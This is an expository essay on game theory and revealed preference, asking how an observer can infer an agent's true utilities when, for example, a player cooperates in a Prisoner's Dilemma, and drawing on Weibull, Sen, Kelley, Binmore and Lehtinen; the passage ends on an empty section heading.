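# Inferring an agent's true utilities when its behaviour departs from the modelled game

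## Games, utilities and the ways an agent can depart from a model

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often want to know what an agent values when they have only its behaviour to go on. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. A common method is to write the situation down as a game, meaning a mathematical description of who can do what and how much each participant values each result, and then to work out what participants with those values would do. If the agent does something else, the observer learns that some part of the description is wrong, but not which part. The problem is to get from the unexpected behaviour back to the agent's true utilities: its own all-things-considered valuation of the outcomes. (Philosophers and economists dispute whether an agent always has such a valuation.)

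A small example contains most of the difficulty. Ann and Bob sit in separate rooms. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect, and an experimenter then pays them in dollars. Ann's payment comes first in each cell:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The observer assumes that Ann and Bob each want as much money for themselves as they can get, predicts that both will defect, and then sees Ann cooperate.

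This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the simplest version by the order of the four payoffs: a lone defector does best, then come mutual cooperation, mutual defection and lone cooperation (here 5 > 3 > 1 > 0). The name comes from a story about two prisoners that the mathematician Albert Tucker made up to explain the game. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the Rand Corporation and ran the first experiment on it in early 1950, when they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in succession. The theoretical solution was to defect in every round, but the colleagues did not. Their play was a departure, meaning behaviour that the modelled game and its solution do not predict. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the report, replied that this did not show that defecting would be irrational in a single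 round, and that people could hardly be expected to reason backwards through a hundred moves.

### The parts of a game

The players are the agents whose choices together determine the result, here Ann and Bob. A strategy is a plan that covers every point at which a player might have to choose. Ann and Bob each move once, without knowing the other's choice, so their strategies are "cooperate" and "defect". If Bob could see Ann's choice first, he would have four strategies, including "do whatever she did". An outcome is what results when each player follows a strategy, and this game has four, one per cell. The game form is the game without the numbers. It consists of the players, the moves, their order and what each player knows when choosing.

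The dollar amounts are material payoffs, which are measured consequences that Ann may or may not care about. They become modelled payoffs when the observer writes them into the game as a hypothesis about how Ann values the outcomes. The two sets of numbers are the same in this example, so it is easy to forget that the modelled payoffs are a guess.

A best response is a strategy that gives a player at least as much as any alternative, given what the others do. If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 3 dollars by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Bob defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is strictly better in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating, and the same is true for Bob. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player could gain by changing only her own. Mutual defection is the only one here, because a player who switches while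 the other keeps defecting loses a dollar, and in every other cell at least one player would gain by switching. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 dollars each, to the equilibrium, which gives them 1 each.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the dominance argument for this prediction requires only that each player knows her own payoffs. In most games, the observer must also guess what the players expect of each other. Here, Ann's cooperation contradicts the model whatever she thought Bob would do.

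### What the numbers mean

The dominance argument uses only the order of the payoffs, so defection still dominates if 5, 3, 1 and 0 are replaced with 7,000, 12, 2 and −50. A utility function is ordinal if only the order of its numbers matters. Any change that preserves this order leaves a function that represents the same preferences for Ann.

Knowing how Ann ranks the outcomes is not enough to predict her choices when they involve risk. Suppose she can have the mutual-cooperation outcome for certain, or a coin toss between her best outcome (she alone defects) and her worst (she alone cooperates). An observer who knows only that she ranks the certain outcome between the other two cannot predict which option she will take. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent chooses among lotteries as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, provided its preferences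 satisfy four axioms. The axioms are that the agent can compare any two lotteries; that its preferences do not form cycles; that a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be offset; and that mixing the same third lottery into two others does not change which of the two it prefers.

The proof also gives a way to measure utilities. The observer assigns 1 to Ann's best outcome and 0 to her worst, then finds the probability at which Ann is indifferent between certain mutual cooperation and a lottery that yields the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. If that probability is 60%, mutual cooperation has utility 0.6, as the observer would expect if Ann valued her own dollars in proportion to their number. If Ann were more cautious, she might require 80%, and mutual cooperation would then have utility 0.8.

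The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If the observer had used 5 and 0 for the two ends, 0.6 would have become 3; with 110 and 10, it would have become 70. In general, if $u$ represents Ann's preferences then so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$, because the expected value of every lottery changes in the same way and their ranking stays the same. No other change preserves her ranking of all lotteries. Squaring the numbers, for instance, turns 0.6 into 0.36, which wrongly implies that Ann would give up mutual cooperation for a 40% chance of her best outcome. Temperature scales are similar, since Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, but a gap that is twice another on one scale is also twice it on the other. Ann's utilities therefore have no natural zero or unit, and the observer cannot tell from her choices and Bob's which of them cares more.

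Economists once took utility to measure something like satisfaction. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to drop the psychology. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first, and to be consistent she must never choose the second when she can afford the first. Utility is then whatever function a consistent chooser's choices maximise. On this reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains, agents maximise utility by definition, and the theory applies to a bee or a firm as readily as to a person. This leaves little room for preference and choice to differ, and some theorists conclude that a cooperator like Ann cannot be in a Prisoner's Dilemma at all. But the same entry recommends constructing utility functions from runs of behaviour that have settled down after learning, not from single episodes,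 so even a follower of Samuelson has reason to be cautious about inferring utilities from one act.

### Choice with mistakes

To get from utilities to a prediction, the observer needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how utilities turn into choices. Exact maximisation is the simplest, and under it a single act of cooperation refutes the modelled game. A more forgiving assumption is logit choice, which machine-learning researchers call Boltzmann-rational choice. If $U_C$ and $U_D$ are Ann's expected utilities from cooperating and defecting, then

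$$\Pr(\text{cooperate}) = \frac{e^{\lambda U_C}}{e^{\lambda U_C} + e^{\lambda U_D}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\lambda (U_D - U_C)}}$$

The number $\lambda$ is Ann's precision. When $\lambda$ is zero, she chooses each action with equal probability, and as it grows, her choices approach exact maximisation. In between, she makes mistakes that lose little utility more often than mistakes that lose a lot.

Suppose Ann values only her own dollars and thinks Bob is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Her expected payoff is 1.5 if she cooperates and 3 if she defects. With $\lambda = 1$, she cooperates with probability $1/(1 + e^{1.5})$, or about 18%. The probability drops to about 1% with $\lambda = 3$ and rises to about 43% with $\lambda = 0.2$.

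Only the difference between the two utilities enters the formula, so adding the same constant to both rightly leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, contrast this with an older rule that makes each option's probability proportional to its expected payoff. Under that rule Ann would cooperate a third of the time, and a 10-dollar fee for turning up would raise the rate to 47%. Multiplying Ann's utilities by ten does change the logit probabilities, in the same way as multiplying $\lambda$ by ten, so a value of $\lambda$ has no meaning until the observer has fixed the unit of utility.

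The calculation above takes Ann's belief about Bob as given. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, added the requirement that each player's beliefs match the other's actual, error-prone behaviour. For Ann and Bob with $\lambda = 1$, this raises the cooperation rate from 18% to about 23%. An observer can assume logit choice without also assuming this equilibrium condition.

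Goeree and colleagues find that a precision of 0.4 predicts a cooperation rate close to the 20 to 25% observed in the later rounds of one Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with similar stakes, though they see no general reason why a value that fits one experiment should fit another. They also note that the theory rules out little here, since the observer can explain any cooperation rate below one half by varying the precision. Rates above one half cannot be explained this way, because this kind of noise never makes the worse option more likely than the better one.

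### Five explanations of one cooperative act

When play has settled down and still does not fit the model, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises the analyst to suspect a mistake about the players' utilities, available strategies or information. Ann's behaviour has more possible explanations, because she has acted only once and may not have been acting on her own behalf. She may have different utilities from those the observer supposed, be acting on payoffs adopted from elsewhere, be playing a different game, hold different beliefs, or have made an error, and any one of these would be enough to explain her departure from the model.

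An agent's utilities may differ from those in the model. If Ann cares about Bob's dollars exactly as much as her own, she values each outcome at the total paid out: 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 if just one of them defects, and 2 for mutual defection. Cooperating gives her 6 instead of 5 if Bob cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if he defects, so it is her dominant strategy and she maximises her utility by choosing it.

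She could also behave this way without caring about Bob. Ann and Bob might belong to a club whose rules require members to maximise its total takings, and Ann might follow the rule even though she would privately like the 5 dollars best. She would then choose by the same numbers, 6, 5, 5 and 2, but they would be adopted payoffs and would not describe what she values.

The observer may also have the wrong game. Suppose Ann and Bob know that there is a 75% chance of another round after each one, but the observer does not. Bob will cooperate until Ann defects and then defect for good. If Ann always cooperates, she can expect four rounds at 3 dollars each, or 12 dollars in all. If she defects from the start, she gets 5 dollars in the first round and 1 dollar in each of an expected three further rounds, or 8 dollars in all. She therefore cooperates in the first round purely to earn more money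 for herself.

Different beliefs can also explain why Ann cooperated, but only if they concern the game itself. Optimism about Bob is not enough, because defecting pays more even if he cooperates, and by a wider margin than if he defects. Suppose the observer has described the game correctly, but Ann wrongly thinks that Bob will see her choice before making his own and will match it with probability 80%. She then expects 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 dollars from cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 dollars from defecting.

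Finally, Ann may want only her own dollars, understand everything and still pick the wrong option. With a precision of 1 and even odds on Bob, she does this between one-sixth and one-fifth of the time, so a single instance is not surprising.

Nor do the explanations exclude one another. Ann could be mildly generous, a little confused about the rules and somewhat careless.

### What unlimited data would settle

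A single act provides little evidence about an agent's utilities, so the natural response is to collect more data. Whether more data would help is a question of identification. Roughly, *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) calls a quantity identified if knowing everything that unlimited data of a given kind could reveal would be enough to determine it.

The standard definitions come from *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950). A structure is one fully specified account of how the data arise. For Ann, it would include the game form and her utilities, beliefs and precision, and it implies a definite probability for everything the observer might record. A model is the set of structures the observer is prepared to consider. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they imply the same probabilities for all the observed data. The model identifies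 a structure if it contains no other structure equivalent to it. Even when the model does not identify the whole structure, it identifies any feature that is the same in every equivalent structure in the model.

Suppose the observer watched a million fresh Anns play the game once each and found that 18.2% cooperated. Assume that Ann follows logit choice, gives even odds on Bob cooperating, and has utility equal to her own dollars plus some fraction $\alpha$ of Bob's. A selfish Ann ($\alpha = 0$) with a precision of 1 fits the data. So does an Ann who counts each of Bob's dollars as 20 cents ($\alpha = 0.2$). Her expected utilities are 2.3 for cooperating and 3.1 for defecting, a gap of 0.8, and with a precision of 1.875 she cooperates at the same rate. The second Ann is kinder and chooses more carefully, but another million observations would not help to tell her from the first, so $\alpha$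 is not identified. The data do put an upper limit on it. In this model, any Ann who cooperates less than half the time must have $\alpha$ below 3/7, since above that value cooperating would have the higher expected utility and she would choose it more often than not.

That limit depends on the assumptions. It changes if Ann does not give Bob even odds, and it has to be recalculated from the start if she thinks he will see her move. Lewbel observes that identification always requires a model, even in purely experimental work. An observer can therefore always get a sharper answer by assuming more, but Koopmans and Reiersol warned against choosing a model in order to identify whatever the researcher happens to be interested in. They said the model should rest on prior knowledge of the subject, and possibly on simplicity.

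No amount of data from this one game can distinguish some pairs of explanations. The generous Ann and the rule-following Ann base their choices on the same four numbers. If they also have the same beliefs and precision, they will cooperate at the same rate however often they play. To tell them apart, the observer needs a different kind of data, such as what Ann does on an evening when the club's rules do not apply.

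## Payoffs that define the game and payoffs that govern behaviour

The same four numbers govern the choices of the generous Ann and the rule-following Ann, but they describe what only one of them values. The phrase "Ann's payoffs" cannot express this difference because it can refer to several things. Three contrasts between those things matter here.

A material payoff is what the experimenter hands over, such as the 5 dollars Ann receives when she alone defects. Her true utility is how good that outcome is for her, all things considered, which may also depend on Bob's getting nothing or on a promise she made him.

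An agent's behavioural payoffs are the function that her choices actually maximise, exactly or roughly. They match her true utilities in the case of the generous Ann, but not in that of the club member.

Modelled payoffs can differ from game-defining payoffs, the utilities that determine which game Ann and Bob are actually in. This gap is the observer's mistake, and the observer can close it by correcting the modelled payoffs. The other two gaps would exist even without an observer.

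People confuse these contrasts because one often causes another. An observer who ignores the difference between dollars and values will enter dollars in the matrix, so the modelled payoffs will be wrong. A more careful observer might work out what Ann's choices maximise and record that as what she values, which is a mistake if she was following the club's rule.

### Thirty-six games on one form

Economists usually define a game by assigning each player a utility for every way the game can end. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, adds a layer of material consequences between the moves and the utilities. He defines a game as a triple $(\Phi, \gamma, \pi)$, where $\Phi$ is the game form. For each play, meaning a route through the game from the first move to the last, $\gamma$ gives the material consequences and $\pi$ gives each player's utility.

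An experimenter controls the first two parts by explaining the rules and paying out the money, but the subjects bring the third with them. Two pairs of subjects who read the same instructions may therefore be playing different games. Because $\pi$ assigns numbers to plays and not to sums of money, a player may value two plays differently even if both pay the same amount. Weibull's example is a person who would turn down money because it was stolen.

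The paper's main illustration is a simplified ultimatum game. A proposer can split a sum of money evenly with a responder, which ends the game, or propose to keep 90% and give the responder 10%. The responder can accept the 90/10 split or reject it, and rejection leaves both with nothing.

A player who is never indifferent can rank three plays in six ways, so two players can have 6 × 6 = 36 combinations of rankings, each a different ordinal game on the same form. The usual prediction for such games is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which every player would also choose their best option at points that play never reaches. Here, the proposer reasons backwards, working out whether the responder would accept a 90/10 offer and comparing the result with an even split. This leads to the even split in 18 of the 36 games, an accepted 90/10 offer in nine and a rejected one in nine,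 so any play an observer sees is the equilibrium outcome of at least nine games.

Early experimenters predicted the accepted 90/10 split, because it is what two people who want only money would arrive at. Weibull breaks that prediction into five hypotheses:

- **H1:** The responder prefers the accepted 90/10 split to the rejected one.
- **H2:** The responder acts on that preference.
- **H3:** The proposer knows that H1 and H2 hold, or thinks it likely enough.
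- **H4:** The proposer prefers the accepted 90/10 split to the even one.
- **H5:** The proposer acts on what he or she knows and prefers.

In experiments, many proposers offered much more than the minimum and many responders rejected small offers, and some researchers concluded that subgame perfection had failed. Weibull objects that these results refuted only the conjunction of H1 to H5. Because H1 is false of many people, the conjunction would fail even if subgame perfection were correct. If a responder would rather reject a 90/10 offer than accept it, and the proposer knows this and prefers an even split to nothing, then the subgame-perfect outcome is the even split, and observing it supports subgame perfection.

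The hypotheses in the bundle can be partly separated. A rejection means that H1 or H2 is false, since the responder moves last and has nothing to guess. An even offer means that H3, H4 or H5 is false, but the observer cannot tell whether the proposer likes fairness or fears rejection.

Ann's cooperation also refutes a set of hypotheses jointly, though a smaller set, because the prediction that she would defect required no hypothesis about what she expected Bob to do. Weibull makes the same point about laboratory dilemmas in general. Experiments are needed to establish whether subjects prefer defecting on a cooperator to mutual cooperation, and if they do not, the experimenter has not given them a Prisoner's Dilemma.

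### Given and effective matrices

The psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut drew a related distinction in 1978, and Kelley applied it to close relationships the next year. As Borden (1983) explains in *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples*, the given matrix holds each partner's outcomes before either has taken the other's feelings into account. Taking those feelings into account produces the effective matrix, which governs what the partners do. Kelley called this step a transformation of motivation.

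In one example, a couple's flat needs cleaning. The man rates his satisfaction at +8 if his partner cleans alone and −6 if he cleans alone. The woman rates hers at +5 if they both clean and −5 if neither does. He may decide that it is only fair to do some of the work, and she may suggest that he take the less unpleasant jobs. They then act on new ratings that conflict less than the old ones.

Kelley thought that partners learn most about each other when one goes out of their way for the other. An outside observer also learns most from such cases, because if the same action is best under both the given and effective matrices, seeing it provides no evidence of a transformation. Borden gave questionnaires to 17 married and 15 cohabiting couples and reported strong evidence of transformations, but also uncertainty about how to measure them. The sample is small, and the evidence rests on the partners'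 reports of their own feelings.

The +8 and −6 in the given matrix already represent feelings about cleaning, so they are not quite material payoffs such as hours or money. The effective matrix governs action, so by definition it contains behavioural payoffs. Whether it also describes what the man values (his true utilities) depends on why he transformed the numbers. He may have come to care that his partner gets some rest. Or he may think that couples ought to share chores, and do his half while still wishing that she would do it all.

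### Two transformations of the dilemma

The same operation can turn Ann and Bob's dilemma into quite different games. Let $x$ be Ann's dollars and $y$ Bob's, so that an altruistic Ann who gives his dollars a weight $\alpha$ has the utility

$$U = x + \alpha y$$

If Bob cooperates, defecting gains Ann 2 dollars and costs him 3, so she prefers to cooperate when $3\alpha > 2$, which means a weight $\alpha$ above 2/3. If Bob defects, cooperating costs her 1 dollar and gains him 4, so she prefers to cooperate when $\alpha$ is above 1/4. Cooperation is therefore dominant only when $\alpha$ is above 2/3, and 0.75 is just above that.

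At intermediate values of $\alpha$, Ann wants to do the opposite of what Bob does. If Bob has the same utilities, the game is Chicken, which has two pure-strategy equilibria, and exactly one player cooperates in each. So as $\alpha$ rises while the dollar payoffs stay the same, the game changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to Chicken, and then to a game in which neither player has any reason to defect.

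Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different transformation in 1999. In their formula people dislike unequal outcomes, and may dislike being behind and being ahead to different degrees:

$$U = x - a\max(y - x, 0) - b\max(x - y, 0)$$

Suppose that Ann loses 0.5 for each dollar by which she is behind Bob ($a = 0.5$) and 0.6 for each dollar by which she is ahead ($b = 0.6$). Her utilities are then as follows:

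| Ann's utility function | Both cooperate | Only Ann cooperates | Only Ann defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own dollars | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Own plus 0.75 times Bob's | 5.25 | 3.75 | 5 | 1.75 |
| Inequality aversion | 3 | −2.5 | 2 | 1 |

With inequality aversion, Ann does best to cooperate if Bob cooperates (3 against 2) and to defect if he defects (1 against −2.5). If Bob is the same, they are in an assurance game. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, both players prefer the first, and each needs some assurance that the other will go along. (Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, which these numbers violate. Raising $a$ to 0.6 or more would satisfy them and would only lower the −2.5, so the game would still be an assurance game.)

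If Ann is averse to inequality, her choice depends on what she expects Bob to do, which it did not in the original dilemma. She cooperates only if she thinks the chance that he will cooperate is above 7/9, or about 78%, so at even odds she would defect. If she instead puts a weight of 0.75 on Bob's dollars, she cooperates whatever she expects of him.

The observer can tell these two Anns apart by letting Bob move first and showing Ann his choice. Both Anns cooperate if he cooperates, but only the altruist cooperates if he defects. Experimenters use such sequential dilemmas to compare utility functions. In *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues had each subject choose an action as first mover and a response to each possible action as second mover, and state what they expected other second movers to do. The best of the six utility functions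 they compared accounted for about 80% of the behaviour.

The 2/3 threshold depends on the payments, so varying them provides another test. An altruist should cooperate with a cooperator more readily when defecting would gain her less or cost the other player more. The economist Martin Sefton and coauthors found both effects across eight sequential dilemmas. Errors in choosing could also produce a similar pattern, so they ran a second study that estimated each person's noise and social preferences together. Most subjects still put a positive weight on the other player's payoff.

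Results like these are about behavioural payoffs. They show that people's choices roughly fit a certain kind of payoff function. That function may describe what people value, or people may be acting on it for some other reason.

### Acting as if the game were different

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that two people with Prisoner's Dilemma preferences may behave as if they had assurance-game preferences, and that both may end up better off as a result, judged by their real preferences.

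Suppose Ann and Bob want only their own dollars, but each chooses as if the inequality-averse numbers were their utilities and trusts the other to do the same. Both cooperate and get 3 dollars each. If they had chosen by their real utilities, both would have defected and got 1 dollar each. An observer who inferred their utilities from their choices would conclude that they disliked inequality and had never faced a dilemma. On Sen's account, both conclusions would be false.

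The arrangement is fragile because Ann would gain 2 dollars, by her real utilities, if she alone went back to acting on them. It is therefore not an equilibrium of the real game, and a moral code or a habit has to sustain it. Acting on assurance preferences does protect her somewhat, since she would stop cooperating once she doubted that the other player would cooperate. If she acted on the altruistic preferences instead, she would keep cooperating with a defector and lose a dollar each time.

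Sen (1974), in *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, gave this more structure by letting a person rank preference orderings as well as outcomes. Ann might think it morally better for people to act on the assurance ordering than on the selfish one, while her own ordering of the outcomes stays selfish. Sen called such a ranking of orderings a meta-ranking. It can explain how someone deliberately acts on preferences that are not hers.

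Whether Ann and Bob are in a Prisoner's Dilemma then depends on which function defines the game. If their true utilities define it, they are in one and have avoided its usual result of mutual defection, but if their behavioural payoffs do, they are in an assurance game, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Ken Binmore and other theorists who take payoffs to be whatever a player's choices reveal would use the behavioural payoffs and see no need for separate "real" preferences. Sen's distinction needs some evidence of those preferences other than the behaviour it is meant to explain.

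### What people choose by and what they experience

Psychologists also distinguish decision utility, which determines a person's choice, from experienced utility, the reward the person gets once the choice is made. *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) begins with a finding by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman. People who think about moving to California expect to be much happier there, chiefly because of the weather, yet Californians are no happier than anyone else. Psychologists call this a focusing illusion, in which people overestimate how much a choice will matter.

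Robson and Samuelson ask why natural selection would produce creatures that make this mistake. In their model, the sensations that reward an agent have a minimum and maximum strength, and the agent may choose wrongly between options whose utilities are very close. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and the agent cannot reliably distinguish options less than 0.05 apart. If evolutionary fitness can lie anywhere from 0 to 100 and utility rises evenly with it, the agent cannot reliably detect fitness differences of less than 5 units.

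Suppose that the agent makes two choices in sequence, and that a good first choice leaves fitness between 60 and 80, while a bad one leaves it between 20 and 40. In the second choice, the agent can notice a difference of a single unit if its utility function climbs from 0 to 1 over only the range that is still possible. But an agent that foresaw this adjustment would expect to feel much the same however the first choice turned out, and would have little reason to get it right. Selection therefore favours an agent that makes the first choice using a utility function that leaves out the adjustment, so that it expects a difference it will not feel.

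If something like this is true of people, satisfaction is a poor guide to how good an outcome is on any fixed scale. Two people might report equal satisfaction because each has adjusted to different circumstances. But the model is an argument about what selection could have produced, and the California finding alone does not show that selection did produce it.

Decision utility corresponds closely to behavioural payoffs, but experienced utility corresponds less well to true utilities. Someone might move to California to look after a sick parent, expecting to be less happy there, and have no regrets when that turns out to be right. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, observes that most proposals for judging welfare when people depart from the standard model of choice equate welfare with well-being. On that view she chose badly, though a view that respects considered choices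 would disagree. The function that supplies the second-period experience in the model also guides the second-period choice, so it is a decision utility as well.

### Telling them apart

One way to look for Ann's true utilities is to remove Bob's move and let her pick one of the four cells herself. If she wants only her own dollars, she takes 5 for herself and leaves him nothing. A selfish Ann who had been acting on assurance preferences only to achieve mutual cooperation does the same. The altruist with a weight of 0.75 and the inequality-averse Ann both pick 3 dollars each. A choice between 1 dollar each and 5 dollars for Bob with nothing for herself separates these two, because the altruist gives Bob the 5 dollars and the inequality-averse Ann takes the even split.

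The test fails if Ann still follows her rule in the new situation. A club member who must maximise total takings will pick 3 dollars each here too, whatever she privately prefers. The test can also fail because choosing an outcome alone is not the same as reaching it with someone else. Weibull guesses that most people would take the 10% if they faced the 90/10 choice in isolation, with no proposer who could have been fairer, though many reject it in the full game. He cites experiments by Armin Falk and colleagues in which responders' willingness to reject an offer depended on what else the proposer could have offered, which suggests that their preferences change with the context. If Ann chooses differently alone than with Bob, she may have been acting on payoffs that are not hers, or she may care how an outcome comes about.

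Alternatively, the observer can ask which function Ann would use to choose her own decision rule. Suppose that an assistant will play for her, either to maximise her dollars or to maximise her dollars plus 0.75 times Bob's, and that Bob will cooperate either way and never learn which rule she chose. A selfish Ann picks the first rule, because it earns her $5 rather than $3. An altruistic Ann picks the second, because she values its outcome at 5.25 and the first rule's at 5. But if the chosen rule would bind Bob as well, both Anns pick the second, because it leads to mutual cooperation rather than mutual defection. If Bob can see her rule and respond to it, a selfish Ann may again have reason to pick one that does not reflect her values.

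Even in the clean version, picking a rule is a choice, and whatever governs Ann's other choices may also govern this one. A loyal club member might pick the club's rule. Someone with the kind of meta-ranking Sen describes might pick the rule she thinks people ought to follow. The observer could ask how Ann would choose a way of choosing rules, but the same doubt would arise.

It would be simpler to ask the agent what she prefers. Weibull suggests having subjects rank the possible plays of the game from most to least preferred, telling everyone the rankings, and asking again until nobody wants to change their ranking. Repetition is needed because one person's preferences may depend on another's. For example, Ann may be willing to be generous only to someone who is also generous. The process may never end if, say, a younger sibling wants to share the older one's preferences and the older one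 wants to be different. There may then be no stable pair of rankings, and so no game to identify.

Subjects may also misreport their preferences. Those who will not go on to play the game have no particular incentive to tell the truth, and those who will play may gain by lying. Experimenters can address this by having each subject play against computer programs that act on the other subjects' stated preferences, so that nobody can influence an opponent by misstating their own. But people may feel differently about an outcome when the opponent is a machine.

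Stated values also often fail to predict behaviour. Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, used games in which two players each chose once from three strategies. Before the choice, they led the players through structured deliberation meant to make their actions more consistent with their stated values and beliefs. Only just over half of the choices were best responses to those stated values and beliefs, compared with the third that random choice would usually have achieved. Allowing for risk aversion made little systematic difference. The mismatches could mean that players misdescribed their values or their expectations, or that they described both correctly but acted on something else.

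## Whether payoffs are defined by what players choose

Each test in the last section was meant to find something behind Ann's choices that could differ from what those choices maximise. The game theorist Ken Binmore has argued since the 1990s that payoffs are a summary of choices rather than something behind them, so Ann cannot have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma and also cooperate. If he is right, an observer who sees her cooperate can be sure that the matrix did not describe her game.

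### Binmore's argument

Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, quotes the argument at length before attacking it. With Ann and Bob in place of Binmore's own players, it goes like this:

1. Ann's payoffs record what she would choose in simpler problems, where she already knows Bob's move. If she would defect on learning that he is cooperating, the observer gives "only Ann defects" a larger number than "both cooperate".
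2. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, she would defect if she knew that Bob was cooperating, and she would also defect if she knew that he was defecting.
3. Her choice therefore does not depend on what she knows about Bob. If she is consistent, she will defect whatever she guesses about him.
4. So if Ann cooperates, she was not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The first step reverses the usual order of explanation by deriving Ann's utilities from her choices. On Binmore's account, the observer assigns defecting the higher utility because Ann would choose it, so the higher utility cannot also be her reason for choosing it. Binmore uses the term "causal utility fallacy" for the claim that she defects because defecting has the higher utility. He counts it as a virtue that this approach assumes nothing about the psychology behind a choice.

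The conclusion would rule out most of the observer's alternative explanations, so a departure could show only that the model was wrong. If Ann was following a club's rule, the numbers she followed are her payoffs. If she blundered, she was inconsistent, and an inconsistent player has no payoffs for the observer to infer.

### Modelling a game and analysing it

Binmore separates modelling a game from analysing it. Modelling means writing down the players' strategies, information and payoffs. Analysing means working out what the players will do, using a solution concept, which is a rule such as Nash equilibrium or the avoidance of dominated strategies. The model must include anything that might motivate the players, and the payoffs can't be changed afterwards. On this view, a critic who says that decent people would cooperate in the dilemma is asking for a different model and has not found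 a fault in the analysis.

Lehtinen thinks this is a sensible rule but doubts that it has much to do with revealed preference. Binmore wants two conclusions, that players in a Prisoner's Dilemma defect and that a cooperator was not in one. One can argue for each of them in either direction, which makes four arguments:

| Conclusion | From payoffs to choices | From choices to payoffs |
|---|---|---|
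| **Players in the dilemma defect** | Defecting has the higher payoff, and players maximise their payoffs | Defecting gets the higher payoff because players defect |
| **A cooperator was not in the dilemma** | With those payoffs she would have defected | Her cooperation sets her payoffs, and so makes the game a different one |

Lehtinen accepts the two arguments from payoffs to choices and rejects the two from choices to payoffs. Binmore does the opposite, and calls the arguments from payoffs to choices "nonsense" because they commit the causal utility fallacy. Lehtinen agrees that a utility number is not a reason to act. But one can still say that Ann chose an outcome because she preferred it, and use the number to describe that preference.

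The direction matters because an argument from payoffs to choices relies on a visible assumption that Ann maximises. This is very plausible here, since defecting gives a selfish Ann a higher payoff whatever Bob does. Lehtinen nevertheless insists that it could be false, in which case Ann would be a cooperator in a real Prisoner's Dilemma. An argument from choices to payoffs rules out such a player by definition.

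That definition works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose Ann wants only her own dollars and follows logit choice with a precision of 1, and the observer gives her each of Binmore's two simpler problems once. She cooperates by mistake about 12% of the time when she knows Bob is cooperating, and about 27% of the time when she knows he is defecting. If the two mistakes are independent, her choices fit a Prisoner's Dilemma only 64% of the time. They fit Chicken 24% of the time and an assurance game 9% of the time, and in the remaining 3% she seems to cooperate whatever Bob does. Her values are the same in all four cases. The observer could reasonably repeat the problems and go by her more frequent choices, but that relies on an assumption about how utilities turn into choices.

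### What choices in a game leave out

Lehtinen has two objections to inferring a game's payoffs from how people play it. One is that if the model is correct, the players are at an equilibrium, so the observer never sees what they would have done elsewhere. This seems the weaker objection, because real players make mistakes and try things out, and the data therefore include choices off the equilibrium. The observer then needs a theory of mistakes to interpret those choices.

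The other objection is that players never choose among all the outcomes. Ann picks a row of the matrix and Bob picks a column, so neither of them picks a cell. Lehtinen uses a small game to show how this can mislead an observer. Ann moves first and goes left or right, and Bob then chooses between two outcomes. Writing Ann's payoff first, he chooses between (2, 4) and (0, 3) if she goes left, and between (3, 2) and (0, 3) if she goes right. Bob would choose (2, 4) on the left and (0, 3) on the right, so Ann goes left and gets 2. An observer who inferred that she prefers this outcome to everything available on the right would be wrong, because she likes (3, 2) best and went left only because Bob would not have chosen it.

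In the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player can choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, yet the dilemma exists only because both prefer mutual cooperation. Suppose a second Ann values every outcome in which Bob defects at 10 more than the selfish Ann does, so that mutual defection is worth 11 to her and cooperating alone is worth 10. She still gains 2 by defecting if Bob cooperates and 1 if he defects, so she gives the same answers as the selfish Ann to both of Binmore's questions and defects whatever she believes about Bob. But mutual defection is her favourite outcome, and if Bob is like her, they have no dilemma. The answers to Binmore's two questions are therefore enough to show that Ann will defect, if she is consistent, but not that she is in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

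Daniel Hausman (2015) argues in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously* that behaviour cannot define some of the preferences in the game's matrix. The matrix represents each player as preferring the outcomes in which the other cooperates, but neither player chooses what the other does. The same problem arises in coordination games. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) describe two players who want to coordinate on either of two actions, *a* or *b*, and who both prefer *a*. Their choices can show that each wants to match the other, but no choice in the game can show that they prefer matching on *a*. An economist who calls *b* the worse equilibrium is therefore relying on preferences that play does not reveal.

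### Choices outside the game

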